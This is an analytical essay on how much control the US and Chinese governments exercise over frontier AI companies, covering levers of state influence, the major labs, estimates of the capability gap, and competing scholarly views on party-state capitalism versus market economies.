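# Government control over AI companies in the United States and China

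## What it means for a government to control an AI company

Most of the companies that train the world's most capable AI models are American or Chinese. In both countries, private founders and investors started nearly all of these companies, and private managers run them day to day. Both governments want useful models for their own ministries and armed forces, want to keep some uses of AI off the market, and want their own country's companies to stay ahead of, or catch up with, the other's. People have long disputed how well either government can get what it wants from these companies, partly because they mean different things by "control".

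A government controls a company to the extent that it can get the company to do what it would not otherwise have done. Political scientists have long used much the same test for power in general. If a company publishes its models for anyone to download because doing so wins it customers, the fact that its government also likes the policy is not evidence of control. But if a company shelves a product after hearing that an official dislikes it, the government has changed what the company did, even though nobody issued an order.

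The definition covers any means of control, including money, since a large enough contract can change a company's plans as surely as a threat can. It also makes control hard to observe, because an observer has to estimate what the company would have done without the government's influence. The most informative cases are those in which a company and the government openly wanted different things and one had to give way. But these cases are a skewed sample, because a company that gives way quietly leaves little trace. Companies in a country with many lawsuits between companies and officials may therefore be more controlled than they appear, while an absence of lawsuits may mean either that companies obey the government or that they are content with what it wants.

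"The government" is also a loose term, because a ministry, a court, a city and a legislature may want different things from the same company. These differences are hard to fit into theories of international relations that treat each state as a single actor.

### Four things a government may want

A government may want to forbid something, such as the release of a model or its sale to a particular customer. It may want to learn what a company has built and how the model behaves before the public finds out. It may want to change how the company does work it already plans to do, such as which customers it serves first or what its chatbot says about a sensitive subject. Or it may want the company to build something it otherwise would not.

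These aims require different abilities. To forbid something, a government needs little more than an order and a penalty that the company fears. Breaches are often easy to spot, since anyone can check whether a website still works. The main difficulty is timing, because once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people have copies that an order to the company cannot recall.

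Seeing inside an AI company is harder for a government, because the company knows far more about its models than any official does. A law can require the company to hand over test results, but someone in government must be able to understand them and notice what is missing. Officials usually need this understanding to redirect a company, because they cannot tell whether it has changed a model if they cannot tell how the model behaves.

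Getting a company to build something takes resources as well as authority. Threatening a company does not supply it with chips, electricity or good engineers, and the company can technically comply with an order by delivering a poor product. A government that often halts companies without warning may also make it harder to get things built, if investors and founders take their money and effort elsewhere. So a state can be very good at stopping companies and bad at mobilising them, or the reverse, and a single ranking of the two governments by "control" would hide that difference.

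### Five levers

A lever is a means by which a government influences a company, and five of them matter most for AI.

Ownership gives a government the rights of a shareholder, which may include votes, a seat on the board or a veto over certain decisions. Regulation covers laws, licences and binding orders, whether they apply to every company or only one. In procurement, a government is a customer that can write conditions into a contract or stop buying. Party organisation means a branch or committee of the Chinese Communist Party inside a company, often called a party cell, and American companies have nothing equivalent. Informal pressure consists of threats, requests and favours from officials without a binding legal order. American lawyers often call this jawboning.

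A government's powers over a company work partly because the company expects that they could be used. A company that knows its government could revoke its licence may do what the government wants for years, even if the government never revokes it.

### Two models of state and company

Scholars who compare economies have two standard models of how states and companies deal with each other, and readers tend to associate one with the United States and the other with China. The American one is the liberal-market model, in which private owners decide what their companies do and the state acts on them mainly through general law, courts and contracts. The name goes back to the political economists Peter Hall and David Soskice, who in 2001 distinguished the "liberal market economies" of the English-speaking tradition from the "coordinated market economies" of continental Europe. *The State and Capitalism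 in China* (Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, 2023) points out that steering by the state is not central to either type. Hall and Soskice were sorting rich market economies, and their label does not measure how much a government can make a company do. Even a state that acts only through laws and contracts may have very strong laws and very large contracts.

The other picture is state capitalism. The phrase began as an insult, which the German Social Democrat Wilhelm Liebknecht used in 1896 to reject the charge that his party wanted state socialism. It became common again after the 2008 financial crisis, when critics of intervention applied it to countries with state-owned companies, national oil companies and sovereign wealth funds. In current scholarly use, according to Pearson and colleagues, it means a mixed economy in which markets and private companies exist but the state keeps a dominant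 role. The state may be a majority owner, a minority investor or a lender, roles that Aldo Musacchio and Sergio Lazzarini distinguish. It also gives subsidies, issues industrial plans and influences who manages companies, and it tends to do so in selected sectors such as defence, energy, communications and finance.

State capitalism, broadly defined, includes democracies such as Brazil, India, Indonesia and Norway. Pearson and colleagues would include Singapore, which has government-linked corporations, but not post-war Japan and South Korea, where governments guided industry closely but private companies dominated the leading sectors. They argue that China has moved from classic state capitalism to "party-state capitalism", in which political control and managing risk take priority over growth.

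Ownership alone is a poor guide to who controls a company. Pearson and colleagues note that the fascist governments of interwar Europe kept private property and promised to protect it, while regulating prices and often telling companies where to invest. They do not class today's China as fascist, citing several differences, including the Communist Party's socialist inheritance. But the interwar case shows that a state can direct companies it does not own. A state can also hold shares that pay dividends but give it no say in how the company is run.

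### The companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, names three American companies that began with AI models as their main business (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and older American technology companies that have invested heavily in their own models, chiefly Google but also Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Gul argues that the contest at the very front is largely among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

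China has many more companies competing in AI. The established platforms, all of which train their own models, are Alibaba (online shopping and cloud computing), ByteDance (the creator of TikTok), Tencent (the owner of the messaging service WeChat), Baidu (search) and Huawei (telecoms equipment and chips). Five independent start-ups have also pulled ahead of the rest since 2023, according to *Built and Owned* (2026), a study by WireScreen, a firm that traces ownership through Chinese corporate filings.

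| Start-up | Base and founding year | Led by | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou, 2023 | Liang Wenfeng, founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer | Private |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing, 2023 | Yang Zhilin | Private |
| StepFun | Shanghai, 2023 | Jiang Daxin | Private |
| MiniMax | Shanghai, 2021 | Yan Junjie | Listed in Hong Kong |
| Zhipu (also Z.ai) | Beijing, 2019 | Zhang Peng | Listed in Hong Kong |

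None of the five began as a state-owned company. They have since received state money, usually through investment funds, but WireScreen warns that it is hard to judge a shareholder's control from its percentage of the shares without knowing who holds the votes and board seats. Tencent has invested in all five and Alibaba in three, although both compete with them. A government with power over Tencent and Alibaba may therefore have indirect influence over the start-ups, at least where the two companies' stakes carry votes.

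The number of frontier developers in each country affects how much control its government has over them. Washington has few to watch, but it could not easily replace any of them, which gives each one bargaining power. Beijing could lose one more easily. Gul argues, in discussing competition, that no single company's failure would remove China from the frontier, and the same is true if the government punishes a company. But Beijing has more companies to monitor, including some whose main business is not AI. Xiaomi, which makes phones and household devices, released its first MiMo models only in 2025. Meituan, a food-delivery company, followed in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips.

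### How far apart the two countries' models stand

By late 2026, published estimates put American models between a few weeks and nine months ahead of Chinese ones. Much of the variation comes from how analysts measure the gap. Some compare scores at one date and state the gap as a percentage. Others find the American model that scored about as well as a given Chinese model and count the months between the two releases.

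The gap between American and Chinese AI models looks small on test scores. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, reported in October that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3 percent, down from about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. It also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which had the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March. The March and May figures almost certainly don't measure the same thing, so these percentages depend heavily on which tests go into them.

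The gap is easier to interpret when measured in months, and it usually looks larger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found that V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed American models released four to seven months before them, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). For most of 2025, openly downloadable models had lagged by six to ten months on such tasks.

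How Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, compares with American models depends heavily on the task. It finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the text ranking run by the testing platform Arena, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the result as a sign that the American lead had collapsed. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. On 41 tasks that required turning a known flaw in browser software into a working attack, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on about 20. The two government institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison, and they describe the results as preliminary.

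Commentators still disagreed in November, and Gul wrote that much of the debate was about whether to count the gap in weeks or months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months and blamed export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. The October percentages predate the American releases of November. Most of this evidence fits a lag of several months, shorter on everyday tasks and longer on the hardest ones.

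China's lag in AI does not measure how much control either government has over its companies. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China still had to catch up in high-end chips and fundamental AI architecture, and a government cannot supply those quickly by giving orders to a model developer. The lag does affect what each government has reason to ask for. China has more reason to push its companies to build, and the United States has more to lose if its companies' work leaks.

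### Three views

Some argue that China's party-state has more control, because the ruling party has power inside companies and few courts or rival institutions can stop it. Others argue that a market economy gives a government more resources to draw on, because it can buy from richer and more capable companies, and the rules make those companies willing to deal. A third view is that the two governments are becoming alike, as Washington adopts methods once thought typical of Beijing and Beijing relies on private companies for work the state cannot do itself.

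People who hold these views disagree about particulars, such as whether a state shareholding decides anything a founder cares about, and whether a party branch steers a company's managers or mostly organises its own members. They interpret each country's standing rules differently, and they dispute whether a large contract gives the government leverage over its supplier or makes the government dependent on it. They also disagree about how far American officials can push a company before a court stops them, how fast each government can halt a company, and whether either can get companies to build things they would not otherwise build.

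## The view that China's party-state has firmer command of its companies

The most careful support for this view comes from Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2021), in *Party-state capitalism in China*. They wanted to explain how China's economy had changed since the late 2000s, and why rich countries had come to fear Chinese companies. They argued that the Communist Party's survival in power now "trumps developmental goals", and that the party increasingly uses its power to discipline private capital as well as to run state companies. They did not rank China against the United States. But if they are right, the party has both a motive and the means to control companies it does not own, including nearly all of China's AI developers.

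### Why "state capitalism" stopped fitting

From the late 1990s to the late 2000s, China looked much like other state-capitalist economies. The state kept the largest companies in energy, telecoms and finance, merged some of them, and pushed them to make money. Private companies were fairly free to pursue profit. China was already unusual in that the party had branches inside state companies and chose their top managers. But officials and business owners mostly shared the same goals of growth and, often, their own enrichment.

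*China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, 2022) traces the change to a run of events that frightened China's leaders. The financial crisis of 2008 cut demand for Chinese exports, and the stimulus that followed left heavy debts. Protests broke out in Tibet in 2008 and Xinjiang in 2009, and popular movements toppled governments in the Arab world soon after. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, leaked secret documents, and in March 2014 press reports based on them revealed that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers. Leaders began to treat debt, market swings and dependence on foreign technology as threats to the party's rule.

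The state's response to the 2015 stock market crash is one example. Between June and September, state funds spent more than 1.3 trillion yuan on shares, and they eventually held stakes in half of all listed companies. Regulators suspended new listings and investigated journalists and traders for "spreading rumors". A government that mainly wanted capital to flow to productive companies would have had little reason to buy so widely. Pearson and colleagues interpret the episode as risk management. They also argue that Xi Jinping strengthened the trend after taking power in 2012, but that it began before him and followed no master plan. If so, the trend could well outlast him.

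### Three signs of the change

In their 2023 book, Pearson and colleagues examine three aspects of the new model: the party's reach into companies, the blurring of state and private ownership, and the treatment of foreign companies.

The party's influence now extends well beyond majority state-owned companies. It has expanded its branches inside private companies, and state bodies have bought golden shares in some media and technology companies. State investment companies have also taken ordinary stakes in listed private companies, usually less than 3 percent. Industrial policy has also widened. Under Made in China 2025, a plan launched in 2015 to upgrade manufacturing and reduce reliance on foreign technology, private companies both receive help and are responsible for delivering results. The first stage of the national semiconductor fund was $21 billion, and local governments' contributions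 raised the total to $77 billion. Private managers run many of these funds and add private money to them.

Chinese companies have become harder to classify as state-owned or private. The country's company law defines the types of state-owned company fairly clearly but does not directly define private companies, which in practice are those that fit none of the state-owned types. Since 2013 the party has promoted "mixed ownership", in which state companies sell stakes to private investors and state funds buy into private companies. By March 2020, about 63 percent of the subsidiaries of state-owned groups had private shareholders.

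Private companies have also taken on work that resembles the government's. Private entrepreneurs founded Dahua, one of the world's largest makers of surveillance cameras, and public bodies buy most of what it sells. Alipay, the payment service that grew out of Alibaba, has helped courts enforce judgments by lowering debtors' credit scores or suspending their accounts. During the pandemic, Alipay and WeChat ran the colour codes used to determine who could enter a shop or board a train. Pearson and colleagues think the blurred line between public and private suits the party, because owners who are unsure how independent their companies are will hesitate to stray far from what officials want.

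Foreign companies have felt the change too. In the 1990s and 2000s, Chinese cities competed for foreign investors with tax breaks and cheap land, but between 2017 and 2021, more than two dozen foreign companies and organisations came under pressure to apologise for "political errors", according to Pearson and colleagues. Marriott, for example, had listed Tibet, Hong Kong and Taiwan as countries in a customer survey. The airline Cathay Pacific suspended staff who had supported the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and its chief executive resigned soon afterwards. These cases are good evidence that the party can make companies obey it politically without owning them. But they don't show as clearly that this power is specific to party rule, because much of the pressure came from the threat of losing Chinese customers, and any government with a huge market could make a similar threat.

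The two models compare as follows.

| | Classic state capitalism in China, late 1990s to late 2000s | Party-state capitalism, since the late 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Protect state assets and create wealth | Keep the party in power by monitoring companies and reducing risk |
| Tools | State ownership in strategic sectors, cheap credit, party appointment of state managers | The same tools, plus small stakes in private companies, more party branches, investment funds and anti-corruption campaigns |
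| Private owners | Officials leave them fairly free to seek profit | Officials expect strategic companies to serve party goals and watch large conglomerates and technology companies as risks |
| Foreign companies in China | Local governments court them | The party expects them to respect its political red lines |
| Reaction of rich countries | Complaints about subsidies, currency and market access | Investment screening, export controls and bans on national security grounds |

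Pearson and colleagues say the model applies mostly to large companies in strategic or dual-use sectors (those whose products have both civilian and military uses), and much less to small businesses. It clearly covers AI developers, since Made in China 2025 lists AI among its core technologies.

### From the model to command

The argument for this view starts with the Communist Party's position above China's ministries, legislature, courts and state-owned companies. Xi told the party congress in 2017 that the party leads "all areas in every part of the country". Ministries and provinces still pursue their own aims, but a company cannot appeal to anyone above the party's leaders. An American company that receives an unwelcome demand from one part of the government can often turn to another part by suing or lobbying Congress, or it can wait for the next election.

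This view rests mainly on the limits of China's courts. Chinese law lets companies sue government agencies, and plaintiffs sometimes win, especially against local offices. But the party leads the courts, and the law on suing agencies does not cover the party's own decisions. Pearson and colleagues write that large private companies have "relatively few protections from increasingly aggressive state intervention". An official's threat is more effective when the company cannot get a judge to block it.

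The party also controls much of what managers and founders care about personally. It appoints the heads of state-owned companies, and since the late 2000s it has inspected, rotated and punished them more often. Private founders do not owe their jobs to the party, but they need its permission for many things and can be imprisoned. In 2020 a court sentenced the property developer Ren Zhiqiang to 18 years in prison for corruption, after he criticised the handling of Covid-19 and called Xi a clown. The same year, regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alipay's owner, days before its launch and soon after its founder, Jack Ma, mocked their approach. In 2018 the state took over the insurer Anbang, which had borrowed heavily to buy prominent foreign assets such as the Waldorf Astoria hotel.

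Other owners learn from such cases what to expect, and those who expect such treatment need few orders. Wang Xiaochuan, who ran the search engine Sogou and later founded the AI company Baichuan, told an interviewer that companies that move with the state can receive "massive support". He said those that want to go their own way will probably find things "more painful than in the past".

A set of security laws puts some of the expected obedience in writing:

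- The National Security Law of 2015 obliges companies to cooperate with national security work.
- The Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015 requires telecoms and internet companies to give investigators technical help, including decryption.
- The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and to keep what they learn of it secret.

The American government can also compel companies to hand over data or help with surveillance. But those who think China has firmer command emphasize that an American company can fight such an order before a judge who does not answer to the president, and sometimes wins.

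This argument is strong on punishment and political loyalty but much weaker on everyday business decisions. Pearson and colleagues say that it is hard to tell how far the party intervenes in what companies decide, or to separate its influence from everything else going on in the economy. An AI developer may censor its chatbot because the rules require it and still choose its own chips, prices, customers and research. The hierarchy gives officials the means to override such choices, but this does not show that they do so.

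### Officials who hold the view

Several Western officials have said that China can command its companies in ways their own governments cannot. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, said in 2019 that China was breaking down the barriers between its military and civilian sectors. He said the US government could not fully copy this because it lacked the necessary authority, and added that free societies should not have such tools of command. Senator John Cornyn argued in 2018 that there was "no real difference" between state-owned and private Chinese companies in the security risk they posed to an American partner. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, described Chinese espionage as "a whole of state effort". A representative of Australia's foreign investment regulator said in 2019 that there was "no such thing as a private company in China".

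In 2020 the political scientist Tim Rühlig saw little reason to think that Huawei particularly wanted to serve political purposes, but concluded that the environment it operated in made full independence impossible. This judgement is more careful than the Australian remark and easier to defend, because it concerns what Beijing could make the company do if it chose.

Most of these statements came from people arguing for a policy. Cornyn, for instance, was sponsoring a bill to widen the screening of foreign investment. The speakers were also assessing risk, and for that purpose it is enough that China might compel a company once, in a crisis. Security officials don't need to show that Beijing usually gets what it wants from its companies, but the claim that it commands them better in general requires that evidence.

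Taking this view too literally did harm in the United States. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and the theft of technology. Andrew Lelling, the chief federal prosecutor in Massachusetts, said that anyone collaborating with a Chinese university or business was "giving that technology to the Chinese government". Investigators overreached in multiple cases and singled out people of Chinese descent. The department ended the programme in February 2022, after it had produced few results.

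### The foreign backlash

Pearson and colleagues explain the reaction abroad as a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make other states feel less safe, so they respond in kind. The theory usually concerns weapons, but here the first move was domestic, when the party tightened its hold on companies to protect itself. Foreign governments could no longer distinguish the companies from the state and began to treat them as its possible instruments.

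American attitudes toward Chinese purchases of chip companies changed quickly. In 2015 the American committee that screens foreign investment approved the purchase of two chip designers, Integrated Silicon Solution and OmniVision, by groups of Chinese funds. In December 2016 President Obama blocked a Chinese bid for the American business of Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment. The Treasury pointed out that some of the buyer's investors had Chinese government ownership and that a state-supported fund would help pay. It was only the third time a president had blocked a foreign acquisition since the committee was created in 1975.

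Cornyn's bill, which Congress passed in 2018, extended screening from takeovers to many smaller stakes in sensitive technology, and Chinese investment in American technology soon fell close to zero. In 2019 the Commerce Department restricted exports to Huawei, and many American allies later shut the company out of their 5G networks. Britain had first relied on a centre that had inspected Huawei's equipment since 2010. Inspectors can look for flaws in equipment, but they cannot certify that its maker would refuse an order from Beijing.

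The party's power to compel companies has drawbacks even when nobody uses it. A Chinese company cannot easily prove its independence, because a demand from the party would override any promise it makes. It may lose customers, investors or chips as a result. Pearson and colleagues conclude that a policy meant to make the party safer has brought it isolation and suspicion, and has pushed China further towards self-reliance.

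Pearson and colleagues also consider rival explanations for the backlash. Realists, who explain world politics by the balance of power, would expect the United States to resist any fast-rising competitor. Pearson and colleagues reply that realism does not predict a conflict fought mainly over companies. To those who attribute the new barriers to American business, they reply that business groups have mostly opposed cutting ties. Their reply about business is more convincing than their reply to realists, because China's technical ability was rising in the same years as the party's control, and fear of one is hard to separate from fear of the other. The backlash is therefore better evidence that foreign governments believe Beijing has firm command of its companies than that its command is as firm as they believe.

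### Objections from China scholars

The legal scholars Milhaupt and Zheng (2015) criticized the distinction between state and private companies years before "party-state capitalism" came into use for today's China. In *Beyond Ownership*, they argued that the Chinese state has less control over state-owned companies than its shareholdings suggest, and more control over private ones. The state collected little or nothing in dividends from its own companies, often failed to carry out major decisions in them, and influenced them mainly as a regulator. The line between state and private companies had been blurred for decades. Companies outside the formal state sector, many of them nominally owned by a whole community, produced 22 percent of industrial output in 1978 and 42 percent in 1993. Such blurring is not unique to China. During the financial crisis, the Obama administration forced out the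 chief executive of General Motors and took 60 percent of the company.

Milhaupt and Zheng describe China's system as one of state capture, which counts against the view that the party-state commands its companies. By state capture they mean anything from bribery to lasting alliances between business and political elites. Large companies of every kind prosper by staying close to officials, winning favours and showing that they can deliver what the party wants. When such a company does what the government likes, it may be obeying, or it may be benefiting from an arrangement it helped to shape.

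Pearson and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that the line between state and private was always unclear in reform-era China, and that businesses may capture parts of the policy process. They quote a Chinese saying that there are no state-owned enterprises, only "an enterprise-owned state", and call it exaggerated but partly true. They regard the political purpose as new, along with tools such as small state shareholdings and stronger party branches. That reply successfully defends the concept, but the argument for command still depends on the party-state's disciplining of companies, because blurred ownership alone shows only that company and state are entangled, and influence can run either way.

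Another objection is that the concept of party-state capitalism is neither new nor peculiar to the Communist Party. Taiwanese economists, among them Chen Shih-meng and Cyrus Chu, used the Chinese term for it to describe Taiwan under the Kuomintang, the nationalist party that ruled the island without interruption until 2000. The Kuomintang ran its own profit-making businesses alongside those of the state. *Varieties of State Capitalism across the Taiwan Strait* compares the two systems and attributes their differences to their leaders' circumstances and commitments. Taiwan's leaders had American assistance and were committed to a liberal market, and small and medium-sized private companies flourished. China's leaders faced tension with the major powers and drew part of their legitimacy from state ownership, so state companies dominated.

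Pearson and colleagues class post-war Taiwan with Japan and South Korea as a developmental state, one that guides private industry towards rapid growth. They set China apart partly because its bureaucracy belongs to a Leninist system, in which a disciplined party runs the state. But the Kuomintang, Taiwan's post-war ruling party, had also reorganised itself on Leninist lines in the 1920s, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. The Kuomintang later allowed competitive elections and lost the presidency. Taiwan's history is therefore evidence against treating such a party's command of companies as permanent, though it does little to refute the claim that the party can command them.

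In the case of AI, the strongest objection is that political discipline can damage the companies the state needs. A common Chinese rule of thumb is that private companies produce 60 percent of the country's output and 70 percent of its innovation. Officials direct so much money to private companies because they know that state-owned ones are unlikely to lead in frontier technology. The political scientist Charles Lindblom observed in 1977 that every government depends on business for jobs, growth and new technology, and Pearson and colleagues think this is also true under party rule.

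Companies have used that dependence. Several attempts to tax homes failed, in part because the tax threatened property developers and their allies in local government. After the financial crisis, much of China's overseas investment was owners moving their wealth out of reach. In 2014 more than 50 private companies founded China Minsheng Investment Group, which the premier, Li Keqiang, endorsed as a future "Morgan Stanley of China". Within five years it had run up more than $45 billion of debt and the central government had to rescue it. Because the state fears instability, it will bail out large companies, which lets their managers take more risks.

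Rithmire (2020) noted "deficits in the party-state's hold over capital" in a working paper on the model, and traced some of them to Beijing's own logic of control. The 2023 book similarly ends by remarking that capital "is not docile". The 2022 article points out that China grew fastest when private companies did not threaten the party, and says it remains to be seen whether companies will be as inventive under discipline that exposes their owners to "even existential" risks.

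Some early evidence from AI is hard to reconcile with the strongest predictions of damage from the 2020–22 campaign against technology companies. Four of the five leading AI start-ups in China were founded in 2021 or later, so founders and investors were still willing to start companies during the campaign and just after it. This does not show that the campaign was harmless, because nobody can count the founders who emigrated or chose safer work.

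## The view that a market economy gives a government more to work with

People who hold this view argue that a government with rich and inventive companies on its territory can buy things that a more commanding government could not get by any order, provided the companies are willing to deal. They can accept that Beijing's orders meet less resistance than Washington's, because they care more about what each government can draw on. Their case combines arguments about private capital, property rights, competition and the spread of technology, which scholars mostly developed to explain other things.

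### Private money

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI) planned up to $828 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to company statements that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) collected in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Most of this money goes to data centres and chips, though some pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. By comparison, the United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence.

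*Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, forecasts that Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, twice the 2025 figure but only 15 to 20 percent of the American level.

| Company | Capital spending | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | 2026, planned |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | 2026, planned |
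| Microsoft | About $170 billion | 2026, planned |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 2026, planned |
| SpaceX | Up to $88 billion | 2026, planned |
| Alibaba | About $10 billion | April to June 2026 |
| Tencent | About $8 billion | April to June 2026 |
| Chinese companies in Rhodium's forecast, including Alibaba and Tencent | About $139 billion | 2026, AI only |

The figures for Alibaba and Tencent come from their accounts, as the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reported in *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026). In the same three months, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $170 billion, based on the totals in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Rhodium's forecast also counts China's three state-owned phone companies, so it overstates the private share.

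The gap is even wider in private investment in AI. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that it totaled $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in 2025. The Chinese figure is quickly becoming outdated. DeepSeek alone has since raised nearly $16 billion in one round, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, though part came from state-backed institutions.

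Supporters of the market view argue that no treasury would pay for a build-out like the American one. A finance minister would struggle to defend it, since four of the five American companies spent more cash than they took in between July and September. China's central and local government venture funds put $912 billion into strategic industries over ten years, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, so a state can raise sums of this size. But the Chinese funds spread that money over many industries, and the five American companies expected to spend nearly as much in a year.

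### A government that binds itself

The best-known argument that investors have more trust in governments whose power is limited comes from North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), which studies England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with rulers who accepted limits on their power. Earlier Stuart kings had forced wealthy subjects to lend to them, repaid the loans late or not at all, and dismissed judges who displeased them. After the revolution, the crown could not raise taxes or change the terms of a loan without Parliament, where many of the lenders and their allies sat. Within nine years the government's debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million, and the interest rate it paid then fell.

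North and Weingast concluded that the same rule affects investors differently when the ruler can revise it at will. Lenders know that a king who sincerely promises to repay may later need the money for a war. By giving up the power to default, the English crown gained access to far more money than it could have seized.

Applied to AI, the argument is that people will pay for a data centre only if they expect to still own it in ten years. An American owner can challenge a seizure in court, whereas a Chinese owner depends more on officials' goodwill. On this view, the United States gives up some power to command companies but has more useful companies to work with as a result.

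The English evidence supports only part of this. It mainly concerns loans to the government, whereas an AI developer's investors lend to or buy into a private company. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996), found that returns on English land hardly responded to the events of 1688, so private property seems to have been fairly secure already. A ruler who accepts limits can borrow more, but it is less clear that the limits greatly increase private investment.

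### Rival suppliers

In a competitive market, a government that dislikes one company's price or terms can go to another. It also learns sooner which products are bad, because customers leave a weak model within weeks and shareholders sell. On 30 October 2026 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because investors doubted that the spending on AI would be profitable.

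The economist János Kornai called the opposite condition a "soft budget constraint". Under one, managers expect the state to cover their losses, so they have little reason to stop a failing project. Chinese banks still face something like it. Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* (2024) describes how these banks find it easier to renew a struggling local company's loans than to write them off, so credit keeps flowing to unproductive industries.

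That describes parts of Chinese manufacturing well but Chinese AI poorly, because Beijing has at least as many rival AI suppliers as Washington. Chinese shareholders also sell when companies disappoint them. The STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, fell 43 percent between late July and late November. Some Chinese rivals are not fully independent of each other. Alibaba, for example, is the largest outside shareholder of MiniMax, with 12.6 percent, according to WireScreen. But American companies have similar ties. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic. Competition is a strong reason to prefer either country's AI industry to a state monopoly, but it gives little reason to prefer one country's industry to the other's.

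### How technology adds to national power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain most from a major technology by using it widely, whereas many accounts of rising powers concentrate on who invents something first and dominates the new industry. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computers, which take decades to change how most industries work. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain in productivity because its factories adopted machine tools broadly. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States stayed ahead by spreading computers through the rest of its economy.

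Ding argues that the spread of AI depends mainly on having many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to a particular factory or office, and on close links between universities and industry. For these reasons, Ding judged the United States better placed than China to spread AI. If Ding is right, the US government can hire from a larger pool of people who know how to use AI, buy products that businesses have already tested, and tax the gains.

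Ding's theory is about national power, and a government with a very productive economy could still fail to make a particular company do what it wants. The theory also doesn't tie diffusion to private ownership or independent courts, since many kinds of states can train engineers.

Newer evidence on AI is mixed. Recorded Future, a security company, agrees that diffusion will probably decide who benefits, but finds it unclear which country leads and notes that Chinese applicants are ahead in AI patents in many industries. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often programmers copied openly published language-model software to work on it. In the weeks around major American policy moves, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project among those linked to China and by 0.012 among those linked to the United States.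 Chinese developers also kept adopting new open models after American interest had levelled off. Copying code falls far short of changing how a hospital or a steelworks runs, which is what Ding's argument requires, but these findings are a reason to doubt that a one-party state must be slow to spread AI.

### Buying cooperation

A government that cannot simply order a company to cooperate can win it over in several ways. It can pay well and write the contract so that the work suits the supplier. It can grant security clearances, which let the company's staff see classified problems that its rivals may not know about. It can also appeal to shared aims, because some founders and engineers want their country's armed forces to have good tools.

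*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) examines how well this works for the US Department of Defense. Bowne, a lawyer with a military background, surveyed decision-makers at AI companies of different sizes for a doctoral thesis, then interviewed some of them about the reasons for their answers. The companies saw the department as an attractive customer but were put off mainly by its contracting rules, which fix the requirements in advance and impose regulations that commercial buyers do not.

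They wanted to negotiate terms, work closely with the customer, revise the product as they went and get the contract quickly. This way of working suits machine learning because nobody knows at the start how well a model will perform on the customer's data. Bowne recommends using "other transactions" more often, a type of agreement that Congress has exempted from most federal purchasing rules.

Bowne's explanation draws on social exchange theory, in which each side stays in a relationship as long as the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and compare well with the alternatives. If that is right, a government can gain influence at little expense by becoming an easier customer to deal with. But Bowne finished the research in early 2023, before AI revenue took off, and a frontier developer in 2026 has different alternatives from a small company looking for its first big customer.

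### Whether politics explains the money

The American lead in capital could come from secure property rights, but it could also come from a bigger market and better access to chips.

The record since 2017 counts against a purely political explanation. Chinese AI companies attracted 48 percent of the world's equity investment in AI in 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), although the party led the courts then as it does now. Investors evidently did not need American-style legal protection, or they believed that officials would leave successful founders alone.

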